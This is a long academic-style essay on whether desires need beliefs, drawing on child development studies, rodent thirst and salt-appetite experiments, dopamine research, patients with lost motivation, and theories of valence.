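A defender of the argument could choose a younger child, but the younger the child, the harder it is to show that she has a desire and not merely a drive. A newborn presumably has no beliefs about her wants, but her crying doesn't show that she wants water in particular. The best example is probably a child of about one who reaches and gestures for one cup and refuses another. Repacholi and Gopnik describe a cautious view, due to Wellman, that infants at this age notice people looking at, reaching for and pointing to things but don't suppose that any mental state lies behind this.

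A one-year-old's want for water and her belief about the cup are enough to explain why she reaches for it. Her behaviour therefore gives us no reason to think she has thoughts about her own wants, though nobody has shown that she has none. Adults, too, can have a want without believing that they have it. Smith's man at the newspaper stand sincerely denies a want he has, even though he is capable of believing that he has it.

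### Predicting what other people will do

A child can want things without being able to explain what other people do. Wellman and Woolley tested whether 16 two-year-olds, with an average age of two years and ten months, could predict actions from desires.

The researchers told the children stories with cardboard characters. In one, Sam wants to find his rabbit so he can take it to school, and the rabbit might be in the shed or in the garden. Sam looks in the garden and finds a dog. The researchers then asked whether he would look in the shed or go to school. In other stories, the character found what he wanted or found nothing. In a separate session, the children said whether the character felt happy or sad. Thirteen of the 16 children answered at least five of the six questions about actions correctly, and 13 did so for the questions about feelings.

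Some of the stories came in pairs. Sam wants a rabbit and finds a dog, while Johnny wants a dog and finds one. A child who thought that dogs simply attract people would expect both boys to stop looking. The children got 69% of these pairs right for actions and 72% for feelings, compared with about 25% for guessing. So they seem to have understood that what someone does depends on which object he wants, not just on what he finds or on a general urge to look for something.

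But a child might imagine looking for the dog and report what she would do. Wellman and Woolley therefore ran a second experiment with 20 children whose average age was three. They told each child that pupils at Betsy's school could do puzzles in the classroom or play with sand in the playground, and asked which the child would prefer. They then told the child that Betsy wanted the other activity, and asked where Betsy would go. In the matching belief stories, the child guessed where Sam's puppy was, heard that Sam thought it was somewhere else, and predicted where he would look.

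The children were right 93% of the time about desires and 73% of the time about beliefs. Seventeen of the 20 answered all three desire questions correctly, but only nine did so for the three belief questions. Nine children got every desire question right and at least one belief question wrong, while only one child showed the opposite pattern. The children did no better than chance on harder belief stories, in which there were markers in both the desk and the toy box but Bill thought they were only in the desk.

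Wellman and Woolley explain how a child could predict actions without thinking about beliefs. Suppose she knows that Jill wants a ball and that the ball is in the kitchen. She can combine Jill's desire with her own knowledge of where the ball is to predict that Jill will look in the kitchen. This works as long as Jill isn't mistaken about where the ball is. In a well-known test, a boy called Max doesn't see someone move his chocolate. Children under about four usually say he will look where the chocolate now is, and older children say he will look where he left it.

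### Do children understand desire before belief?

Wellman and Woolley conclude that children understand desires first and add beliefs later, when desires alone fail to explain what people do. In *The practical other*, Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) think the youngest children do not yet understand desires as states of mind. On their view, which they call teleology, a young child explains actions by facts about what is good and how to get it. She might think her father is going to the kitchen because he needs a drink and there is water there, without considering what he wants or believes.

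A child who reasons like this could pass many of the tests. Sam's rabbit is still missing, so he has a good reason to keep looking. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, explain how the same account would apply to the broccoli test. An infant may suppose that broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas.

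Such a child would have trouble predicting where Max will look, because there is no good reason to look where the chocolate no longer is. She should also have trouble when two people want incompatible things, because she thinks of outcomes as simply good or bad, rather than good from one person's point of view and bad from another's. Perner and colleagues therefore predict that children will start to understand conflicting desires and false beliefs at about the same age, around four.

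They cite a game in which three children threw dice to collect beads, and the first to fill her stack won. Players could take beads from a shared supply or from each other. Children who passed the false-belief test took beads from other players two and a half times as often as those who failed it. This fits the prediction, but a child might understand that her rival wants to win and still dislike taking the rival's beads.

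In *Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?*, Proft, Hoss and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations. They had 81 three-year-olds race a puppet called Sticky towards a prize. In one version, a spinning wheel decided whether the child or Sticky moved forward on each turn. In the other, the child always moved and the wheel decided whether Sticky moved too. The second version is more demanding because the child gains the same either way, so she has a reason to care about the outcome only if she considers that Sticky also wants to win. The researchers sometimes asked what each player wanted and sometimes let the child choose where the wheel would stop. In both versions, the children were better at saying what the players wanted than at answering questions about false beliefs, but in the competitive version they had difficulty choosing the better outcome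 for themselves. The bead game may therefore have underestimated what young children understand.

Desires to do something wrong provide another test. Earlier studies asked children how a boy feels when he pushes someone off a swing because he wanted to. Children under four tended to say that he feels bad, which fits Perner and colleagues' account. However, to answer, they had to work out an emotion as well as a desire. Schünemann and colleagues instead asked children to recall what a character had wanted. The children did better with desires than with false beliefs, perhaps because recalling a desire is easier than working out where a mistaken person will look. But they also found bad desires no harder than neutral ones, which that difference would not explain.

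Perner and colleagues have stronger evidence about belief. In one story, a mother puts sweets on a high shelf, which her son can reach but her small daughter cannot. The son takes them to his room. Asked where the sweets would be if the daughter had come instead, most seven- and eight-year-olds wrongly say they would be in her room. In another version, the mother mistakes her son for her daughter, and children make the same error about where she thinks the sweets are. They seem to work out the mother's belief by asking what would have happened if it were true. This may explain why false beliefs are hard to understand, but it does not show that children must master false beliefs before they can understand conflicting desires.

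On balance, the evidence favours the view that children understand desires before beliefs. Proft and Schünemann work in the same department and share collaborators, but separate experiments on language also support this view. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* found that three-year-olds interpret sentences with "want" as adults do, even when the desire conflicts with their own, at an age when they still misunderstand sentences about someone's false beliefs.

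This dispute has a limited effect on the argument about water, because both sides are asking when children understand desires, not when they have them. Wellman and Woolley assume that two-year-olds have desires and act on them deliberately, and they point out that a child could do so without a concept of desire. If Perner and colleagues are right, the argument is stronger, because children want water for years before they fully understand what wanting is.

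### Does she want water without any beliefs?

Children act on beliefs that they cannot put into words. A toddler looks for her bottle in the bag where she last saw it, even if her father has since taken it out. Similarly, the child who wants water cannot yet say "I want water" or "I believe the cup holds water", but unless she has that belief, we cannot explain why she reaches for the cup and not for the toy. She will learn to say "I want water" first, but this research does not show that her wants come before her beliefs.

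The example therefore shows that a child can want water without saying or believing that they want it, but not that they can want it without any beliefs at all. Everyday explanations can hide the role of belief because they often mention only the desire. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a woman who opens a window "because she wanted to let in more oxygen". We leave out her belief that opening the window will do this because everyone shares it.

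Some wants also depend on beliefs about what one will enjoy. In *Beliefs about desires*, Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues told four- and five-year-olds about two puppets who had each chosen a rambutan, a tropical fruit. One puppet knew what rambutans tasted like and the other had never tried one. After a bite, one said "Yum!" and the other said "Yuck!" All 16 children said the puppet who knew the fruit had liked it. In another version, one of the puppets changed her mind after tasting the fruit, and 15 of 16 children said it was the one who had never tried it before. So by four or five, children understand that someone can choose something because she expects to like it and turn out to be wrong.

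The inexperienced puppet wanted the rambutan because she believed she would like it. That belief is about the fruit and her own tastes, not about whether she wants the fruit. The thirsty child's want may depend on a similar belief, that water will relieve her thirst, if she has to learn this before thirst can become a want for water. Her want may even involve a wordless belief that it would be good to drink, which is roughly how Perner and colleagues think young children make sense of what other people do. She could have either belief without ever having thought about what she wants.

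## How does a drive become a want for water?

Most of the evidence on whether a child has to learn that water relieves thirst comes from rats and mice, because researchers can control what a young animal has drunk and cannot do the same with a baby.

### What makes an animal thirsty

When an animal loses water, its blood becomes more concentrated. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, the first neurons to respond are in two small brain structures, the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis. These structures lack the blood vessel lining that keeps many substances away from cells in most of the brain. The review *Neural circuits underlying thirst and fluid homeostasis* reports that some neurons in the subfornical organ also respond to the hormone angiotensin II when blood volume or pressure falls.

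*TMEM63B channel is the osmosensor required for thirst drive of interoceptive neurons* identifies the protein TMEM63B as a sensor for concentrated blood. When researchers silenced the subfornical neurons that make this protein, dehydrated mice stopped drinking water but still consumed salt.

Oka, Ye and Zuker (2015), in *Thirst driving and suppressing signals encoded by distinct neural populations*, tested whether activating such neurons is enough to make a mouse drink when its body doesn't need water. They used a virus to give excitatory neurons in the subfornical organ a light-sensitive protein, so that light from an optical fibre would make the neurons fire. In over 90% of trials, mice that had already drunk as much as they wanted looked for water and drank it when the light came on, then stopped within a few seconds of it going off. During a 15-minute session in which the light was on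 half the time, sated mice drank nearly 8% of their body weight, about as much as mice that had gone without water for two days. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports a similar experiment, in which stimulated mice licked 508 times on average and control mice three times.

The mice wanted water in particular. They ignored mineral oil, glycerol and honey, and refused water that was bitter or very salty. Oka and colleagues also found neurons that suppress drinking. Activating them cut thirsty mice's licking by more than 80%, but hungry mice still took sugar, and salt-deprived mice still took salt.

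Stimulating thirst neurons makes mice work for water as well as lick. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* describes experiments by Allen and colleagues in which sated mice pressed a lever for water, at a rate that depended on how much the researchers stimulated the neurons. Mice also learned to press a lever that gave no water and only switched the stimulation off. Learning to repeat an action because it ends something unpleasant is called negative reinforcement, and *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* takes this to be how thirst works.

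Zuker told Medical Xpress (2015) that the behaviour of the mice was "independent of learning, experience, or context". The experiment does not support so strong a claim, because it tested only adult mice. They were at least six weeks old and had been free to drink until then, so experience might already have linked their thirst to water.

Learning also affects how thirst ends. Drinking relieves thirst well before the body absorbs the water. To find out why, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, used sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but its body gains no water. Sham drinking still quietened the thirst neurons for tens of minutes, and the effect was larger the more the animal drank. But the effect faded with repeated sham drinking. Liu and colleagues conclude that quick relief is a learned prediction of the body's future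 state. The animals had learned to expect water in the blood after water in the mouth, and they unlearned this when it stopped being true.

### Why would a thirsty rat press a lever?

Rats do not naturally press levers when they are thirsty, so a rat that presses one for water must have learned to do so. It is less obvious how thirst comes to control the pressing. According to the lecture slides *An Interface Problem*, the psychologists Dickinson and Balleine observed in 1994 that researchers had not agreed on how drives such as hunger and thirst regulate even simple goal-directed acts.

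Dickinson and Balleine hold that a drive has no direct effect on how much an animal values the outcome of a learned action. They therefore reject the first half of the natural answer, which is that thirst makes water more valuable to the rat and the rat then does whatever it has learned will bring water. In their view, the animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state, a process they call incentive learning. If they are right, a rat that has only ever drunk a certain liquid when sated will not work harder for it the first time it is thirsty.

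*Preference vs Aversion* describes one of their experiments, published in 1991, which tested the idea with disgust instead of thirst. Rats first learned to press a lever for sugar solution. The researchers then made all of them ill, half immediately after consuming sugar and half after a delay long enough that they formed no aversion to it. Next, half the rats in each group tasted sugar again and the other half received water. Finally, the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, so they could rely only on what they had already learned.

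| When the rats became ill | What they received next | Lever pressing in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after sugar | Sugar | Fell |
| Immediately after sugar | Water | No such fall |
| After a delay | Sugar | No such fall |
| After a delay | Water | No such fall |

The rats with the delayed illness show that neither being ill nor tasting sugar again was enough to reduce pressing. The most telling group became ill immediately and then received water. These rats had acquired an aversion to sugar, but they kept working for it because they had not yet tasted it again and found it nasty. Similarly, a man who was sick after eating oysters might still book a table at an oyster bar and discover only when the plate arrives that he can't face them.

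Incentive learning raises the question of why drives and learned preferences usually agree. If thirst guides some actions and a separate system of preferences guides others, an animal might lick water eagerly but make no effort to get it. *An Interface Problem* suggests that animals are aware of bodily states such as hunger and revulsion because this awareness helps keep the two systems in agreement. A rat that notices how it reacts to sugar can adjust its preferences to match, although the match will be loose and sometimes out of date. Dickinson and Balleine consider this looseness an advantage because it frees goal-directed action from "the tyranny of primary motivation".

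The mice that pressed a lever for water when researchers stimulated their thirst neurons are not a clear counterexample. They had probably drunk water while thirsty many times before, so they could already have learned what it was worth in that state.

### Do young rats have to learn to look for water?

The best animal in which to look for an untaught link between thirst and water is one that has never been short of water. W. G. Hall and his colleagues did a series of experiments of this kind with young rats. Rodents lick, lap and swallow by reflex from birth, according to a summary of Hall's research grant on Grantome. According to Myers and Hall (2001), in *Effects of prior experience with dehydration and water on the time course*, dehydration makes rats as young as two days old swallow more of the water an experimenter puts into their mouths.

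*The Acquisition of an Appetite* reports that a dehydrated rat of weaning age does not seek water to drink, although its body has responded to dehydration since soon after birth. When the researchers kept young rats from becoming dehydrated, the rats took longer to start seeking water. But a single pairing of water with dehydration could be enough to establish the behavior.

Myers and Hall found that rats drank more of their water early in a test, when dehydrated, if they had previously begun to drink while dehydrated, which is the kind of experience that incentive learning requires. Simply having been dehydrated, or being familiar with water, made no difference. The rats with the relevant experience didn't drink more in total, so the untrained rats could evidently drink enough once they got going, but were slower to start.

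Rats normally learn to look for water as they grow up. A pup gets both food and water from its mother's milk, so it doesn't need to look for water separately until it starts to eat dry food, which makes it thirsty. Almost every rat therefore learns this at about the same age. A behaviour can be universal in a species, and look like an instinct, even though each animal has to learn it.

Hunger may develop in a similar way. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes Moll's finding that after going without food for the first time, young rats ate much less than they needed, but quickly learned to eat more.

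Human babies also get their water from milk at first. By the time a one-year-old reaches for a cup, she has probably drunk water while thirsty many times. The results from rats make it plausible that these experiences taught her to want water when thirsty, but nobody can test this by raising a child without them.

### A sudden want for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed that an animal can sometimes want something it has only ever found disgusting. Wanting something therefore does not always depend on having enjoyed it before.

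In one experiment, researchers trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the chamber wall. When one lever appeared with a certain sound, the rat received a squirt of 9% salt water, about three times as salty as the sea, in its mouth. A lever on another wall signalled sugar solution, and a third lever signalled nothing. The rats did not have to press any of the levers. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

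After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that put their bodies into a state like severe salt deficiency, which laboratory rats normally never experience. The next day, the salt lever appeared again, but no salt water followed. The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared and began to sniff, grasp and nibble it. They pushed it down over ten times more than on any earlier day. They had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so they could not have learned from experience that it would now taste good. When the researchers gave them salt water later that day, their facial reactions suggested that they liked it. The rats treated the other two levers much as before. Once their salt levels returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the 9% solution again.

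Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the pull of a cue depends on the current state of the body as well as on past learning. In simplified form, the pull of a cue *s* at time *t* is

Ṽ(s_t) = (r_t + log κ) + γV(s_{t+1})

Here *r_t* is the value the animal has learned to associate with the cue, κ stands for its current bodily and brain state, and the last term is the value of what comes next, discounted by γ. In the state the animal was trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. For example, a salt lever might have a learned value of −2. If a lack of salt raises κ to 100, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6, the lever's pull becomes about +2.6, leaving out the last term.

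The equation alone doesn't explain why only the salt lever became attractive. If κ rose for every cue, the lever that predicted nothing should also have become attractive. Robinson and Berridge's explanation is that the rats remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, and a lack of salt made that taste attractive, whatever it had been like before.

The result seems to contradict Dickinson and Balleine, who found that an animal must taste something again before a change in its value affects behaviour. Robinson and Berridge accept that rats newly short of salt have failed to perform learned actions that would get them salt. They suggest that the kind of learning matters, because a bodily state can immediately change an animal's response to a cue that predicts a taste, but an action performed to get an outcome depends on a remembered value, which the animal can update only by tasting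 the outcome.

This explanation fits most of the evidence, but the two kinds of learning are hard to separate. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which a lack of salt directly increased how often rats pressed a lever that had delivered salt. They point out that such a lever is both a cue for salt and a means of getting it. That is reasonable, but it makes their account harder to test, because an animal can also see almost anything it can press.

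### Does motivation need built-in concepts?

A rat that has never lacked salt could not have learned from experience that salt tastes good during a deficiency, so evolution must have supplied the link between the two. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that such cases should not surprise us. Many animals come to know things that their experience does not contain or does not settle. Natural selection can produce this knowledge because an animal with a mutation that makes it reliably develop useful ideas will tend to leave more offspring than one that has to consider every possibility. The paper argues against the "blank slate" view that the mind begins with only general-purpose ways of learning, which work the same way whatever they are applied to.

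Tooby and colleagues think that evolution shaped motives and concepts together, because a motive needs a way to pick out the right target. An animal can learn by trial and error which actions lead to water, but only if some results, such as relief from thirst, already count as good. Thirst is an easy case because a change in the blood and a wet mouth are enough to mark success. Fear of predators is harder. An animal that had to learn it from experience might die in its first encounter, so it needs some built-in way to tell predators from harmless animals. They argue that people have evolved special procedures for reasoning about mothers, predators, coalitions and social exchange. Sterelny's example of a primate rising in its group presents the same difficulty, since no single sensation marks success.

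The argument gives good reason to think that motivation needs some built-in content, but it leaves open how much of that content counts as concepts. A salt-deprived rat needs a taste to become attractive when its body is in a certain state, without having to understand what salt is or that its body lacks it. A defender of the blank slate could accept this and say that evolution supplies only a short list of attractive and unpleasant sensations, from which the animal learns everything else. That reply works quite well for thirst and salt, but much less well for fear of predators.

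### Could preferences have come before beliefs?

Philosophers who study how minds evolved have mostly tried to explain belief-like states. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett begins with preferences instead. He uses the word for a state that ranks the actions open to an animal according to the condition of the animal and its surroundings. When an animal is dehydrated, for example, actions that lead to drinking rank higher.

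Spurrett argues that preferences evolved because they make choosing between actions more efficient. An animal uses the same mouth to drink and to eat, and the same legs to approach and to flee, so it has to settle which to do first. Actions also differ in how much energy and time they take and how dangerous they are, and their benefits may be as different as water, food, rest or a mate. To weigh all of these against each other, the animal needs to value them on a single scale.

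Spurrett also argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. He points to model-free reinforcement learning, a method in computer science in which a program begins with an arbitrary policy for what to do in each situation. After it acts, the program compares the reward it received with the reward it predicted, and uses the difference to adjust the policy. Over many trials it can come close to the best possible policy without storing a description of how its environment works. He takes this as proof that a system can have useful preferences without anything like beliefs about the world.

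He recognises two weaknesses in the proof. The first is that programs of this kind are often given much of their knowledge. One that learns chess usually gets the position of every piece and does not have to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight. The second is that they tend to lack bodies, which animals have always had. The first weakness seems more serious, because a system that must work out its own situation may need something closer to a belief. Even so, the proof makes it hard to argue that every preference must rest on a belief.

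### Is what the animal learns a belief?

Hall's young rats may have learned only a preference in Spurrett's sense. After a rat has drunk while dehydrated, dehydration may move "approach water" up its ranking of actions. Myers and Hall favour an associative explanation, which doesn't require the rat to think that water relieves thirst. The rat may still think this, since on either explanation an experienced rat would start to drink sooner.

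The rats that stopped pressing for sugar must have learned more than a ranking of actions. In the standard form of this experiment, they taste the sugar again in a different chamber, away from the lever. Pressing never brought them sugar that they found disgusting, so a stored ranking would not have changed. To press less, they had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had just found out about sugar. They had learned that the lever delivers sugar, which is plausibly a belief about means, because it can be true or false and was false during the test.

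What the rats learned about the sugar itself is harder to classify. They may have come to believe that sugar now tastes nasty, and this belief, combined with a basic preference for avoiding nasty tastes, may have produced a derived preference against it. Dickinson and Balleine's description of incentive learning as learning about one's own reactions fits this reading. Or tasting the sugar may have changed how much the rats wanted it without giving them any belief about its taste. Rats that had the aversion but had not yet retasted the sugar behaved as though they were mistaken about what it would be like, which gives the first reading some support. But a desire can also be out of date, so their behavior does not decide between the two readings.

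In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the animals' thirst neurons became less active in response to a false prediction, which experience then corrected, much as evidence corrects a belief. But Spurrett, following Sterelny, counts a state as belief-like only if it draws on several sources of information and can help to determine more than one kind of behaviour. In this experiment, the prediction only turns thirst down. The salt rats' memory of what the lever meant easily meets the second condition, since it made them retreat from the lever on one day and approach it on another.

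Learned beliefs of this sort direct a drive towards particular objects, but they do not explain why relief from thirst is worth having. The value of that relief seems to be innate. The salt experiment supports distinguishing drives from learned beliefs, because a change in the rats' bodies reversed what they wanted without giving them any new evidence about the lever or the salt. A lack of salt may still trigger an innate belief that salt would be good, but the rats' behaviour can be explained without one.

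Incentive learning also weakens the view that beliefs are inert and drives produce action. If Dickinson and Balleine are right, thirst will not make a rat press a lever that it knows brings water unless the rat has also learned what water is worth to it when it is thirsty. So a drive can fail to produce a learned action, just as a belief can.

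## Can knowledge survive when motivation is lost?

If beliefs cannot move an agent to act by themselves, an agent that loses all its motivation should stop acting but keep its knowledge. This is hard to test because we infer what an agent knows from what it does, and an agent with no motivation does nothing. Researchers have therefore restored an animal's motivation and then checked what it knows. They have also studied people who no longer start anything by themselves but still respond when asked.

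### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others, is central to motivated behaviour. *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995) describes mice bred to lack an enzyme that dopamine neurons need to make dopamine. The neurons looked normal, but a few weeks after birth the mice moved very little and stopped feeding. Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues (1999) report in *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice* that such mice died at three weeks old. Within minutes of an injection of L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, the mice became more active and ate more than ordinary mice.

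*Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* (Palmiter, 2008) reports that a daily dose restores feeding for about ten hours. A mouse that ate well in the morning therefore ignores the same food at night, though it seems unlikely to have forgotten what food is. Its body also still detects the need for food. *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004) describes giving the mice insulin or a drug that deprives cells of glucose. Their blood sugar responded much as it should, but unlike ordinary mice, they did not eat.

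A maze experiment by Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues tests knowledge more directly. According to *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on the experiment, the researchers gave the mice caffeine, which gets them moving without dopamine, and let them explore a T-shaped maze with food in it. On a later day they gave the mice L-DOPA, and the mice showed that they had learned where the food was. They had therefore learned this while their brains contained no dopamine.

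Other results complicate the example of the mice. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) gave mice a choice between a lever that delivered food and one that did nothing. Mice on L-DOPA learned to press the right lever as well as ordinary mice did, but mice on caffeine never came to prefer it. The simplest explanation is that the mice on caffeine did not learn which lever delivered food, in which case a lack of dopamine prevents some learning as well as some action.

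It is also unclear how much motivation the mice have lost. In *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice*, mice on caffeine alone preferred a place where they had received morphine, so something other than dopamine drew them there. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that 72 hours after their last dose of L-DOPA, the mice began to feed as often as ordinary mice but ate less. The paper concludes that they had not lost the motivation to eat. It also notes that they have trouble with hard pellets, so some of their apparent indifference to food may be difficulty in eating it.

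### People who answer but do not begin

Some people with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, lose almost all spontaneous activity. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three such patients, who had normal intellectual abilities and few or no problems with movement. They became active when someone prompted them. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) adds that such patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them.

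*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* gives more detailed histories. A 64-year-old retired police officer never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without it, and seemed as satisfied eating dishes he used to dislike as eating his old favourites. A 19-year-old woman lay down under an umbrella on a beach and stayed there for hours after its shadow had moved, until her parents found her badly sunburnt. A 60-year-old university professor, who used to start work at three in the morning, would sit opposite his neurologist in silence until asked a question, and then answer briefly and appropriately. His memory was intact, but not all of his thinking was normal, as he did very badly on a test in which the patient has to work out the rule for sorting a pack of cards.

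These patients seem to fit Hume's view, since they can tell you what they know but do nothing with it. But answering a question is also an action, and a Humean will say that the patient, like Bromwich's Margot, must want to answer. An opponent could say that the patient answers simply because he sees that an answer is called for. The professor's account of his life supports the opponent a little. "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm," he said, and he ate only "by principle". If we take him at his word, his belief about what he ought to do moved him to act. A Humean will reply that he had a desire he did not feel, or that he acted from habit, and he did describe his teaching as mere routine. His remark doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that a person can lose enthusiasm and still have some source of action.

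*Disconnecting force from money* tries to find where the connection breaks. It compares 13 patients who had lost self-activation with 13 patients with Parkinson's disease who were off their medication. When the researchers told them how hard to squeeze a handgrip, the two groups did equally well. They then offered money that depended on the force of the squeeze, and measured how well the skin conducted electricity, which rises with emotional arousal. The two groups' skin responded to the money in the same way, but only the Parkinson's patients adjusted their grip to the sum on offer. The patients without self-activation seem to have registered what the money was worth without this affecting how hard they tried. (The comparison was with other patients, so it doesn't show that their skin responses were normal.)

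Healthy people can show the opposite pattern, in which a reward motivates them even though they cannot say what it is. Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, found that people squeeze harder for larger sums even when they cannot report how much is at stake.

If the patients have lost motivation but not knowledge, a drug that restores motivation should get them acting again. Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, gave L-DOPA to KD, a man of 41 who still had a normal IQ after his strokes but had no interest in anything. He had lost his job and not got round to claiming unemployment benefit. In one task, he had to look at a target as fast as he could, and only targets on one side earned money. Healthy people took 206 milliseconds to look at the side that paid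 and 219 to look at the other, whereas KD took about 235 for both. An hour after a single dose of L-DOPA, he took 211 milliseconds for the side that paid and 238 for the other. The difference disappeared when he stopped taking L-DOPA and reappeared when he took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. While taking ropinirole, he also talked more freely and found a job.

KD is only one patient. The rewarded side also changed without warning every 10 to 14 trials, so perhaps he cared about the reward but hadn't noticed which side offered it. Adam and colleagues think an effect on learning can't be the whole explanation, because his sensitivity to reward came and went with the drugs.

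L-DOPA did nothing for LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide with brain damage from a heroin overdose. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues followed him for three years after the overdose (*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, 2019). He slowly recovered much of his motivation anyway, and between months 15 and 36 his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%, but his poor planning and memory hardly changed. His injuries were so widespread that it is hard to say which of them mattered. Still, his case and that of KD, who lost his motivation but kept a normal IQ, are fairly good evidence that motivation and thinking depend on different parts of the brain.

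### Patients who know what is right

Beliefs about what one ought to do are a harder test for the Humean than beliefs about where the food is. According to moral internalism, moral beliefs are "essentially motivating" (Holton's phrase), so a person who was not moved at all would not really have the belief.

In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, an area behind the forehead and above the eyes, are counterexamples to the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. The best known is EVR, an accountant who had a brain tumour removed. He kept his high intelligence and reasoned well about moral dilemmas in the laboratory, but he lost his jobs, his savings and his marriage. Patients like him also lack the usual skin response to disturbing pictures, which Roskies took as a sign that their moral judgements no longer move them.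 They used moral language normally before the damage, so she thought it implausible that they now mean something else by "wrong".

Michael Cholbi replied in 2006 that we attribute beliefs to people partly on the strength of what they do, so we can't assume that a patient who says the right things but isn't moved by them believes what he says. This is close to Bromwich's point about Margot and the turtles. Cholbi's reply protects internalism from this kind of evidence, but only by counting the lack of motivation as evidence against the belief. In 2008 Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine made the more damaging objection that the patients may not lack moral motivation. The laboratory tests were about imaginary people in imaginary dilemmas, not about what the patient himself should do now. EVR's disasters look more like bad planning than indifference to right and wrong, and a flat response to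 a picture of an accident is weak evidence of whether someone is moved by the thought that he ought to keep a promise.

Smith's version of internalism would survive even if Roskies were right about the patients. As Holton explains it, to judge an action good is to judge that one would desire to do it if fully rational, and rational people come to desire what they judge they would desire if fully rational. A patient who made the judgement without having the desire would then be less than fully rational. But this version treats the judgement and the desire as separate states, as Humeans do. The patients' cases therefore threaten only the stronger claim that a moral belief moves everyone who has it, and it isn't clear that they refute even that.

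### Wanting without liking

The mice and the patients also raise the question of what exactly is lost when motivation is lost. Kent Berridge, one of the psychologists behind the salt experiment, distinguishes "wanting", the pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Researchers measure wanting by how readily an animal pursues a reward, and liking by how it reacts when it tastes one.

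Dopamine seems to matter for wanting but not for liking. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that leaves 70% more dopamine than usual in the gaps between their neurons. They were keener than ordinary mice to get a sweet reward at the end of a runway, but they showed no extra pleasure at the taste of sugar. Taking dopamine away reduces wanting, but according to the review *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease*, removing it from the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain, does not dull an animal's pleasure in food. In *Reward without Dopamine*, Cannon and Palmiter (2003) tested mice that cannot make dopamine, using a device that counts licks. The review reports that such mice still markedly prefer sugar solution to water, so a mouse that starves beside its food may still be able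 to enjoy it.

The rats in the salt experiment are the best evidence that an animal can want something it doesn't expect to enjoy, since they had never enjoyed the salt they went for. However, they may have expected to enjoy it this time, if their lack of salt made the remembered taste seem pleasant. Holton recalls Anscombe's example of someone who says "I want a pin" and, when he gets one, says that his wish is gratified and puts it down. Many people would hesitate to say that he had really wanted the pin, which suggests that our ordinary idea of desire includes some prospect of satisfaction. Berridge's "wanting" doesn't include one, and in that respect it is closer to a drive.

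### Is thirst a command or a description?

Many philosophers now think that drives represent something, as knowledge does, although this section has so far contrasted the two. Thirst feels bad, and philosophers call the felt goodness or badness of such states "valence". Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, compares two theories of what valence is.

According to imperativism, valence is a command. The unpleasantness of thirst amounts to "less of this!", where "this" is the experience itself, and the pleasure of drinking amounts to "more of this!" Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward defend a version in which the command refers to the whole experience, including the command itself. According to evaluativism, which Carruthers defends, valence represents how good or bad something is for the animal's survival and reproduction. The animal doesn't need a concept of goodness for this. Carruthers compares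 it to the rough sense, which we share with many animals, that one crowd is larger than another, which doesn't require counting.

Imperativism is attractive because it treats an unpleasant state as a command to do something, which directly explains why the state moves us. It also fits the finding that mice learned to press a lever to switch off their thirst neurons. But this finding doesn't settle whether imperativism is true, because an animal would also have reason to end its thirst if thirst represented something as bad.

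Carruthers's main argument is that valence (pleasure or displeasure) carries information about value, whether or not it is also a command. Eating when hungry and drinking when thirsty have helped animals survive for so long that evolution has fixed their value, and animals learn the value of other things by association with these. Valence tracks this value, and it influences choice as it does because it tracks it. On the leading theories of representation, that is enough for valence to represent value.

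Carruthers then argues that commands add nothing to the explanation. Suppose you bite into an apple and it is nicer than you expected. Your brain raises the value it has stored for apples, so you are more likely to choose one next time. When you choose, you weigh each option's value against how likely you are to get it and how much effort it will take. Carruthers can describe all of this in terms of value, without mentioning commands.

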